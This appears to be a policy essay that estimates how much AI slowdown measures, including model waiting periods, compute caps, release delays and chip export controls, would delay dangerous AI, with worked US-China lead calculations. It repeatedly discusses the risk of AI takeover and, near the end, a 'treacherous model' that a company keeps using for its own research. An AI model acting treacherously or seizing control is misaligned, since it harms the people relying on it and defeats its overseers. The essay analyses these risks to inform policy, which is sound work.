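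The wait repeats with every new model, and each wait delays the start of the next. To use invented numbers, suppose a company has just finished a model that would let it build the next one in 160 days, and that each new model doubles the speed of research. The following generations then take 80, 40 and 20 days, so the company builds four generations in 300 days.

If researchers must wait 14 days before using each new model, they spend those days working with the previous one, which is half as fast, and lose seven days' work per generation. The four generations now take 167, 87, 47 and 27 days, for a total of 328. The first generation takes 4% longer than without the wait, and the last takes 35% longer. The proportional delay grows because research speeds up while the wait stays the same length.

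With a 90-day wait, the company finishes its newest model before it is allowed to use the previous one, so for a while its researchers work with a model two generations behind the newest.

| Waiting period | Example: delay after two generations | Example: delay after four generations | Lifland's median: AI research fully automated | Lifland's median: nearly all white-collar work automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
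| 14 days | 14 days | 28 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 days | 60 days | 110 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 months |
| 90 days | 90 days | 155 days | about 2 months | about 5 months |

The example's numbers are invented, so their close match with Lifland's medians means little. But the example shows why the delay can be longer than any single wait and why it keeps growing between the two milestones.

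It also shows that the estimated delay depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If a new model makes research only 10% faster than the last one did, going without it for two weeks delays research by little more than a day. Waiting periods therefore cause the most delay if AI already drives much of AI research, and some evidence suggests that it does. Tech Trenches reports that METR thought around 80% of the recent speed-up inside Anthropic probably came from the company's own use of AI. But METR also found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and its estimate of the speed-up itself ranged from 1.3 to 3 times.

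#### Häggström's 84 days

Häggström made a separate, much simpler estimate. He supposed that Anthropic would build six more generations of Claude before losing the ability to stop its AI from taking control, and that research would stop completely during a 14-day wait for each generation. The six waits would add up to 84 days, or a little under three months.

He meant these assumptions to be generous, and wrote that six generations might be a gross overestimate. Research would also continue during the wait, because staff would have the previous model and could plan experiments to run afterward. If they worked at half speed, as in the example above, six generations would add 42 days of delay. At two-thirds speed, the delay would be 28 days, the same as Lifland's median for the later milestone.

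So Häggström, the harsher critic, credits the 14-day wait with about three times as much delay as the forecasters do. Lifland calls the wait "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the technique, while Häggström finds it so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. They disagree mostly because they compare the wait with different alternatives. Häggström compares the 84 days with what Anthropic could do if it gave up the project altogether. He says he would normally be delighted by three extra months of life, but that a company on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever its rivals do. Lifland also wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, but he compares the wait with the current situation.

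#### What the estimates assume

The figures for the legal wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous. Congress would have to pass a law within weeks to meet that date, and Tech Trenches notes that Amodei named no bill text, sponsor or committee for the speed limit. Amodei's proposal also covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could improve its model in many small steps and argue that no step was significant. Regulators could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that had completed its wait.

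The figures for the 14-day wait apply only if Anthropic keeps it up for as long as it matters, and Anthropic has promised only an experiment. If it waits once and then stops, the delay will be a few days at most. Lifland also describes the estimates as medians of wide distributions with high uncertainty. If only one company waits, rivals may reach the capability first, so when it first arrives anywhere in the world depends on what they do.

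Whether a delay of this size is large depends partly on how much time is left. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised if, without some slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. For someone who expects full automation in one to two years, two weeks add 2 to 4% to the time remaining. In one example, the AI Futures Project supposes that a year and a half passes between AI that fully automates programming and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Five extra months would lengthen that period by more than a quarter, and four weeks by about 5%.

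The project would prefer a much longer wait. In the summer, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. According to the post, this rule has a political advantage because it causes a long delay only if AI actually speeds up AI research. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast can accept it without expecting to give up much. Under the rule, the public would also get to use new models before companies use them to develop their successors, which is the reverse of what happened with Mythos.

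### Limiting computing power

A waiting period restricts one input to research, the newest AI models. A compute cap restricts another, the computing power a developer may use to make models more capable. To estimate the cap's effect, we need to know how much progress depends on computing power.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated this delay for one metric of AI ability, the time horizon. It is the length of the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the computing power that developers used also grew exponentially.

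Their theory starts with two relationships. The time horizon depends on the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. And algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which also take computing power. In symbols, with Y for the time horizon, C for training compute, A for algorithmic efficiency and E for experimental compute:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

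The number λ shows how strongly experiments speed up algorithmic progress, and β shows how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's total research compute, everything comes down to one equation:

**growth rate of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute**

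ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates for six years, the whole multiplier must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon, which would then double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

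To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so the comparison isolates the effect of compute. The theory predicts that plotting both quantities on logarithmic scales gives a straight line, with the same slope for every family. The researchers fitted a single slope to 30 data points, and it accounted for about 91% of the variation once each combination of model family and test had its own starting level. Llama's developers trained every model size on the same data, so some sizes used their compute less efficiently than others. Adjusting for such differences raised the figure to 95%. The researchers did not consider the test decisive, because the line flattened somewhat for the largest models and there were only two families.

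They then used OpenAI's forecast of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028, to estimate how much later AI would reach various milestones. An agent that can do a month-long task half the time would arrive in 2033 rather than 2029. One that succeeds 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the period of slower growth.

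Anthropic said in June 2026 that the doubling time had fallen to about four months, so these dates are based on a trend that is now too slow. The relationship between compute and progress may hold up better than the dates, and it applies whether growth slows because money runs short or because a government limits it. But the research group Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow soon even without new rules, so a limit that only matched this slowdown would have no effect. Epoch AI's reasons are that investors will want returns before they spend more and that larger projects take longer to complete.

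Another, deeper difference from the AI Futures Project's model is that Whitfill and colleagues assume only computing power limits research. This rules out a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI on a fixed supply of chips. Under that assumption, a waiting period would cause no delay, because it takes away no computing power. METR's findings suggest that AI labour matters, at least inside Anthropic. Someone who disagrees with METR has reason to expect much less from waiting periods and to rely on compute caps.

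#### A cap of 15%

Larsen and Dean propose a cap on the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research. In their example, a company uses 64% for this research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, including safety. Under a cap, it would move most of the 64% to customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the phase in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by about a year.

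They call this a rough estimate, but a quick calculation with the compute-only theory gives a similar answer. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute to less than a quarter. Because the cap is a percentage, research compute still grows with the company's total supply. The delay is therefore roughly fixed, and lasts until the supply has grown enough to offset the cut. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing power has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, or about fivefold a year. At that rate, 15% of the supply equals the original 64% after about eleven months.

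The calculation has obvious weaknesses. The 64% is an illustration, and one company's supply may not grow at the world's rate. If supply grew only threefold a year, the delay would be about sixteen months. Still, two quite different methods give a delay of roughly a year, many times longer than either of Anthropic's own measures would achieve.

Larsen and Dean think that even a year of delay would most likely be too little to prevent AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to put a more lasting policy in place. The AI Futures Project's summer proposal is a stricter version. It would have companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving 5% for capabilities. The forecasters assumed that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so they modelled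 the effect of using 10% for capabilities.

A cap slows research immediately, and most of the delay comes while AI is still relatively weak, whereas a waiting period causes little delay at first and more as AI takes over the research. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rated caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but would ideally combine the two. The project's forecasters think extra time is most valuable late in the process, when more capable AI can help with safety research, which favours a waiting period. A cap is more useful if there is a real chance that the dangerous stage is only a few months away.

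#### Checking a cap

A cap would be easier to check than a company's private training schedule, because almost everything a developer does with its chips leaves a record. Dean and Larsen describe how checking could work on the proposal's website. The company would log who ran each job, on which chips, for how long and with what data. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research. A third-party auditor would verify the result.

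Sorting the research is the hard part, because plenty of it makes models both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count all of that as capabilities work. A company could also get an outside firm to do some of the research. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic system would fail against companies trying hard to get around it, but think that further checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company under a 15% cap could actually be using 21% for capabilities work. At fivefold yearly growth, its delay would shrink from about eleven months to about eight, so most of the delay would remain. The same logs would show whether anyone had used a new model during its waiting period.

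### How much of a delay comes back afterwards

Another problem with a pause is the compute overhang that Belrose warned about in 2023. When the pause ends, developers will have saved-up computing power and better algorithms to use all at once. They may also have more money, because a training run that promises a bigger jump in ability than usual will attract more investment.

Fast progress after a pause could cancel the delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if progress can then largely return to where it would otherwise have been. If the limit never ends, or rises slowly, progress doesn't jump. And if developers bought fewer chips because of the limit, they will have fewer to catch up with when it ends.

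The net delay also depends on how far away the dangerous capability was when the pause began. Suppose everyone pauses for a year, and progress then runs at one and a half times its usual speed until it has caught up. A capability that was six months away arrives 16 months after the pause began, a net delay of 10 months. One that was two years away arrives after 28 months, a net delay of 4 months. One that was three years away arrives on its original date, because the overhang has undone the whole pause by then.

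This counts against early pauses. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that time is most useful during a "critical window", when AI is close enough to being dangerous that researchers can study the real problem, but not yet dangerous. A short pause long before the window delays it without lengthening it. If developers are still catching up when they reach the window, it gets shorter. In the example above, they would cover the last six months' worth of progress in four. The piece criticizes the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter called for on these grounds.

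I would be too quick to conclude from this that an early pause is useless.

A pause that shifts everything later gives governments and safety researchers more calendar time, even if the critical window stays the same length. They can use some of that time for work that doesn't need the newest models, such as securing data centers or writing rules.

#### What evidence there is

No government has paused AI development and then allowed it to resume, so nobody has observed an overhang of this kind. The closest example is the boom that began in 2022. Second Thoughts describes how what it needed already existed before ChatGPT came out. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and the chips were also well suited to training language models. Huge amounts of text were already digital. Once companies saw a use for these chips and text, AI computing power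 grew a thousandfold in about four years.

That episode shows that stored-up resources can feed very fast growth. It is weaker evidence that fast growth after a pause would cancel out the delay. The growth took years and enormous investment, and the factories had expanded to serve gamers, with no restriction on AI to slow them. The lead times Epoch AI describes also limit how suddenly progress can rebound, since a company that needs a much larger data center has to build it first.

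The rebound would be faster if the chips were already installed. Under Belrose's assumption about prices, a dollar would buy only about 15% more computing power after six months. But if the world's total AI computing power kept growing fivefold a year through a six-month pause, it would more than double. Companies would have good reason to keep buying chips if the pause let them continue serving customers.

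A compute cap has the same weakness. The chips that a company moves from research to customers stay in its data centers, so it could move them back if the cap ended suddenly. In the example with a 15% cap, research compute would jump more than fourfold. Having to turn away paying customers might slow the company down, though perhaps not in a race. Anthropic's six-week delay, by contrast, is too short to create much of an overhang. Most of the overhang would come from research that continues during the delay, and Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days already accounts for that.

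#### Letting the pressure out slowly

The simplest remedy is to lift a limit gradually. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends caps that rise over time, at a rate regulators can change as they learn more. Developers then use up part of the overhang while the caps are in place, and the slowdown can continue through the critical window instead of ending before it. A cap that rose from 15% to 64% over two years would allow a steady increase instead of the jump that would follow a sudden end. The paper would combine a cap with a progressive tax on research compute below it. Companies become willing to pay more as the potential gains rise, so a tax automatically lets them use more compute. For the same reason, it slows them less over time unless the government keeps raising it.

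Another remedy is to stop the resources from piling up. Governments could limit how many chips companies make or stockpile, but according to the piece, this would probably be very costly because it could mean blocking new chip factories. Restricting algorithmic research would be even harder, because governments would have to tell companies and universities what they may study.

The AI Futures Project calls unused chips "dry tinder" and worries about them most under a long international agreement, which could collapse after chips had accumulated for years. It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence, to stop a country from breaking such an agreement and using its stockpile. It considers this less important for a slowdown in one country, which would probably last a year or so at most before rivals caught up.

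The longer a limit lasts, the harder it becomes to enforce. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to reach the forbidden level of capability, so companies and countries that could not have afforded it at the start may be able to later. The reward for breaking the limit also grows, because the first developer to break it gets a bigger jump in capability.

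## Allowing for what rival countries do

If every American developer slowed down together, another country, nearly always assumed to be China, could still develop a dangerous capability just as soon. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, said in September that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge over China, according to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Amodei partly agrees. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead.

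The objection combines two different losses. China might reach the dangerous capability before the US does, so the world gains less time than the slowdown lasted. Or the world might gain all of that time, but the US ends up with a smaller lead. To estimate either loss, we need to know how far ahead the US is and how fast Chinese developers would advance if American progress stopped.

### How far ahead the US is

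Since 2023, an American company has always had the top model on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. These figures cover models released up to December 2025. Most later comparisons show similar gaps. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have been only four months behind since January 2026.

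Single tests can make the gap between American and Chinese models look much smaller than broad measures do. China's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, though Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* cautions that this is only one measure of hacking ability. On a broad index by the firm Artificial Analysis, the leading Chinese model had 47 points in late November, while Claude Fable 5.2 had 65.

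These comparisons all use public release dates, which probably understate the American lead. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, adds about two months to the lead for this reason.

### How much China gains by following

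Following the leader in AI costs less than leading. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones (distillation), wait for specialised training data to get cheaper, and read about or steal methods that have already worked. Because of this fast-following, the speed of China's AI progress depends partly on America's.

Distillation works well because the leader has already done the hard part. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from what succeeds. A follower can train directly on the successful attempts. When DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from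 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic says that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

The most influential estimate of what this is worth comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. According to ChinaTalk's account of IFP's method, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, judging by how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past. IFP then used the scarce experimental evidence, including DeepSeek's, to estimate that distillation lets the Chinese companies make up about six and a half of those months. The remaining gap of about six and a half months is very close to the one Epoch AI measures.

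A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so IFP in effect counts each doubling as three and a quarter months. Winning back six and a half months is therefore equivalent to two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The 13-month figure could easily be wrong, so its close match with the measured gap offers limited reassurance. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of 14 to 29 months. The much shorter real lead would then need an explanation, such as more fast-following or Chinese researchers getting more out of each chip.

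In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI doubts the second explanation because companies with more chips can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers, and new methods spread in both directions. Distillation is different because it mostly helps the company that is behind. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it cuts the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. IFP's estimate of six and a half months counts only distillation, so ChinaTalk suspects that fast-following as a whole is worth somewhat more.

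*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that itself uses distillation, makes a serious case on the other side. It describes the copied outputs as mostly starter data, with the big jumps in ability coming afterwards, when developers run their own reinforcement learning. China also has plenty of experts who could write the starter data, though this would be slower and more expensive. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic accused, denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Neither company is neutral, since Moonshot would rather have credit for its own research and Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw the copying.

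### A six-month halt

The AI Futures Project estimates that the raw American lead is four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely.

By IFP's numbers, Chinese developers normally reach today's American level in about seven months, with the help of models that American companies release in the meantime. With no help at all, they would need about 13 months. During a halt they would get no new American models but could still copy the ones already on sale, so they should take roughly seven to 13 months. A year is toward the upper end of that range.

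Now suppose that the US leads by seven months and all American developers stop for six.

| | Chinese progress during the halt | US lead afterwards | Time until China draws level if the halt continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| China does not depend on US models | 6 months' worth | 1 month | 7 months |
| China needs a year to catch up | 3.5 months' worth | 3.5 months | 12 months |

In both cases the world gains the full six months and replacement is zero, because China has not yet passed the point where the US stopped. The US loses either half of its lead or nearly all of it, depending on how much China relies on American models. The results would be the same if American developers instead worked at half speed for a year and Chinese progress slowed in proportion.

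A longer halt is riskier. If it lasted 12 months and China did not depend on American models, China would catch up after seven months and be five months ahead at the end, so the world would gain only seven months. If China needed a year to catch up, the world would gain all 12 months and the two countries would end up level.

So on either assumption, the claim that "if the US slows down, China wins" is false for a halt of a few months, unless the US lead is much shorter than seven months. The claim becomes plausible for a halt of around a year.

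### Slower development and later release

The US could instead let companies develop models at full speed but make them wait longer before release. If American companies held every model for an extra six months, their research would continue, but Chinese developers would have to learn from older models. ChinaTalk expects the American lead, counting unreleased models, to stay about the same or even widen. It estimates that lead at about nine months now and 13 or 14 months if China could not quickly follow American releases. A longer wait could move the lead toward the higher estimate.

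To the public, the opposite would seem to have happened. American models would come out six months later, so the best Chinese model would at first appear to be only one month behind. Anyone judging the race by public rankings might conclude that the policy had been a disaster.

A release delay also stops protecting people once a comparable Chinese model is free to download, because criminals can then get similar abilities from that model. At present that would happen after about seven months, or somewhat longer if the delay itself slows Chinese developers. Like the decision to withhold Mythos, a release delay doesn't restrict research inside the companies, so the US loses little of its lead.

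Measures that cut computing power slow research, but they reduce a country's lead by less than the size of the cut might suggest. Each further step in capability takes several times more computing power, so losing most of it sets a developer back by only a few steps. Larsen and Dean's cap, which lowers the share of computing power for capabilities research from 64% to 15%, would shrink a 16-fold American advantage to a little under fourfold. At IFP's rate, the US lead would then be about six months instead of 13, or three instead of six and a half after allowing for distillation. The US would lose about half of its lead but stay ahead, provided that Chinese companies kept dividing their own computing power as they do now. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that the US would lose a chunk of its lead under restrictions of this kind, but probably not all of it.

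### How a slowdown could cost more than this

These estimates could all be wrong in the same direction. If the lead is four months, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and China does not depend on American models, a six-month American halt delays the most advanced AI by only four months and leaves China two months ahead. A government that regards Chinese leadership in AI as a catastrophe would not want to rely on a central estimate of seven months and a weak guess about distillation.

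American companies are also trying to end the dependence. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who are copying the models on a large scale. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the measures keep working, China's progress will no longer slow down much when America's does, and each month of an American halt will shorten the US lead by a full month. But the lead should also grow toward 13 months, so the US could still halt for about a year before losing it.

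Chinese developers may be more inventive than their record as followers suggests. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference, and DeepSeek has invented methods that American companies study. Some Chinese companies are already wary of imitation. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying can help a company catch up but makes it hard to overtake. An American halt would push other Chinese companies away from imitation too, since they would soon run out of new models to copy.

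Qian doubts that enough researchers would move to China during a slowdown to make a decisive difference. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay far less, and they have too few chips for researchers to try out many ideas. Qian's argument seems right for a one-year slowdown but is less reassuring about a much longer one.

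The same is true of China's own chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The bank UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Both forecasts could come true, because Chinese chipmakers could supply most of a small total. China could also use its chips more effectively. The 16-fold advantage compares individual companies, and a Chinese government that thought the race was decisive could pool several companies' chips in one project.

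Probably the best argument against slowing down now is that the US may need its lead later. If it gives up three and a half months of a seven-month lead this year, it will have only three and a half months to spare when AI gets close to being dangerous. A few months could also matter much more by then, if AI has made research several times faster. The AI Futures Project, which favours a slowdown, accepts that slowing early would on the face of it have this drawback. Its members disagree about whether slowing aggressively today would be clearly good or roughly neutral. Someone could therefore take AI takeover very seriously and still want to save the lead for later.

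### What theft does to a lead

A lead is much less useful if a rival can steal the leader's models. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies are far from secure against the spies of a powerful state. If they race to superhuman AI without better security, China might have it almost as soon as they do. Slowing AI development while quickly improving security could leave the US further ahead.

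Suppose that American companies were seven months ahead in research, but Chinese spies could copy any new American model within a month of its training. The real American lead would be one month, whatever the public tests showed. If the companies paused for six months and used the time to make theft impossible, their research lead would fall to three and a half months, but theft would no longer shorten it. Their real lead would therefore grow by two and a half months.

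The example depends on two assumptions that critics can fairly question. The first is that security can improve enough during a six-month halt to stop a determined government, which is hard. The second is that companies can't improve security as quickly while they continue to train models. Security engineers and AI researchers are mostly different people, so a company could do both. The halt still helps in one way, because there is no stronger model to steal until the protection is ready. That was part of Anthropic's stated reason for postponing its next pretraining run.

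Going faster preserves a lead over rival countries only if those countries can't steal the companies' work. Even if theft is likely, slowing down may still have drawbacks.

### Chip export controls

The US also tries to slow China directly by restricting exports of advanced AI chips and of the machines and memory needed to make them. This is a partial measure too, because it covers only one input to AI and one group of countries. 80,000 Hours reports that the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of these controls.

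China has found many ways around US export controls on chips. According to Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, the first chip rules, in 2022, let Nvidia sell slightly modified chips that DeepSeek later used. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then made about three million chip components for Huawei through a front company. Together, those components gave China as much computing power as a million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The middle estimate of 660,000 would have been about a third of China's total computing power.

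Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centers, mostly in Southeast Asia, which was legal until recently. In one case, engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, intending to train a model there and fly it home. IFP estimates that rented chips now provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth.

Enforcement can make a difference. After the US government threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries.

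#### The November rule on rented chips

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department extended the controls to rented chips. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that the rule will matter a good deal if the department enforces it, because rented chips provide a third of the computing power China can use for its most advanced models.

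The six months in the title refer to a lead in computing power, and a quick calculation gives a similar figure. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (in Russian) reports that IFP expects China's supply to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027. At that pace, China would need roughly five to eight months to replace a fifth to a third of its supply. The immediate loss in capability would be smaller, because losing a third of the usable computing power is a little more than half a doubling, or about two months at IFP's rate.

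Individual companies could suffer much longer delays. Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but the new rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to a Reuters source cited by Lin. Someone familiar with Moonshot said that its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. But larger Chinese companies could make up for part of what these smaller ones lose, since Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

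#### The net effect

To estimate how much the controls have added to the American lead, we need a baseline without them. IFP provided a partial one. It estimated that if Nvidia could sell China unlimited H200s, which are advanced chips but not the newest, the American advantage in computing power would shrink to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold. The table converts these ratios into months at IFP's rate and assumes that fast-following closes half of the lead in every case.

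| US advantage in computing power | Lead from computing power alone | Lead after fast-following |
|---|---|---|
| 29-fold (today's controls with no renting or smuggling) | 16 months | 8 months |
| 16-fold (today) | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 6.7-fold (unrestricted H200 sales, smaller effect) | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.2-fold (unrestricted H200 sales, larger effect) | 1 month | less than 1 month |

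On these figures, keeping H200s out of China adds between two and six months to the lead, and renting and smuggling reduce that gain by about a month and a half. Both estimates are rough because IFP produced the ratios in separate studies, which may not cover the same chips.

US policy does not account for all of the two to six months. The US has allowed sales of H200s to China since January 2026, subject to licensing, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off to protect its own chip industry. If Beijing changed its mind, much of the lead from the missing H200s could disappear without any change in American rules.

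Export controls on their own hardly delay the arrival of dangerous AI, because the US would build it first anyway. They might even bring it forward slightly, because American companies are short of chips and most of the chips that China cannot buy go to customers in the US. For someone who worries about AI takeover, the controls are useful mainly because they let the US slow down for longer.

The US might not use the extra time to slow down. Anthropic argues that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure democracies a commanding lead by 2028, and Amodei wants that lead so that there is room to go slower. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before they were comfortable slowing down, nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, a government can always delay a slowdown on the grounds that it needs a larger lead first. A government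 could easily set one, for example by promising to begin a three-month slowdown once the lead reaches nine months.

### What an agreement could buy

One country can slow down for a year or so on its own, but the AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could allow a slowdown of years, possibly decades. Its length would then depend on whether both sides kept their word and how soon companies elsewhere could afford to build dangerous systems, rather than on the size of the American lead.

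Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, far longer than the US lead, so international coordination is probably necessary. He criticizes Amodei for implying that a slowdown in the US alone might be enough. Amodei could be right if safety research needs only one more year, but if it needs ten, a US-only slowdown would have to end long before the research was finished.

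An agreement is much harder to get, since at least two governments that distrust each other have to accept it. Chinese officials made no concrete commitments in July talks about distillation alone, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Still, the possible gain is so large that even a small chance of success is valuable. A 10% chance of a ten-year agreement gains as much expected time as a certain one-year slowdown.

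How rival countries respond affects how we should judge export controls. Noahpinion argues that China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if the US were comfortably ahead, in which case the controls would both help the US stay ahead and make cooperation more likely. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), agreeing that the US should stop antagonizing China if superintelligence is going to require a treaty. Amodei's plan combines a slowdown with tighter controls, which helps explain the Global Times' hostile reaction to it.

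Lowering the chance of a ten-year agreement by more than five percentage points would lose more than six months on average, since six months is 5% of ten years. So tighter controls that did this would lose time on balance, even if they added six months to the US lead and the US used all of it to go slower. Nobody has good evidence about how much the controls would change the chance of an agreement, or even whether they would lower it. But supporters of the controls should count this possible loss as well as the months added to the lead.

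The US could slow down alone and still seek an agreement. Lifland proposes that it pause first and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing, while the US looked for ways to slow China. If China kept going at full speed during the talks, the negotiators would have about a year.

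## Turning extra time into a change in risk

A year's delay makes AI takeover less likely only if something gets safer during that year. If developers do exactly what they would have done anyway, but a year later, people gain a year of life and the chance of disaster stays the same. How many percentage points of risk a month of delay removes depends on the kind of danger, what people do with the month, and how close the dangerous systems are when the delay comes.

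### Dangers that grow with waiting and dangers that don't

In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation, so it builds up for as long as the situation lasts. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 unless someone can deflect it. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, such as switching on the first AI that could overpower its makers, and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes.

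Delay makes a state risk worse, because people are exposed to it for longer. Delay on its own does not change a step risk, but the risk falls if people use the time to prepare and rises if a careless developer overtakes a careful one in the meantime.

Suppose that taking the step today carries a 30% chance of disaster, and that another month of work would lower this to 29%. The chance of getting through safely would rise from 70% to 71%, a proportional improvement of about 1.4%. Waiting the month therefore improves the overall odds if the state risk is below about 1.4% a month. In general, the best time to take the step is when the proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the state risk, a rule that Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits to a 2021 paper by Binder.

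A state risk of 1.4% a month, or about 16% a year, would be enormous. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the state risks before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. If so, even fairly slow safety work justifies some waiting.

The background risk may not stay low, though. Bostrom now expects that if the world changes suddenly around the time AI approaches human level, the change is more likely to make it more dangerous than safer. AI near that level could help people make new biological weapons, run huge swarms of drones, or raise the stakes between countries until one of them starts a war. A pause that leaves a very capable model in a poorly guarded data center also adds risk each month.

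AI takeover is only partly a step risk. Developers will train many successive models, and a company that uses a treacherous model for its own research is in danger every day the model runs. Slowing down helps with such a model only if someone uses the time to find out what it is doing or to switch it off.

### What people can do with the time

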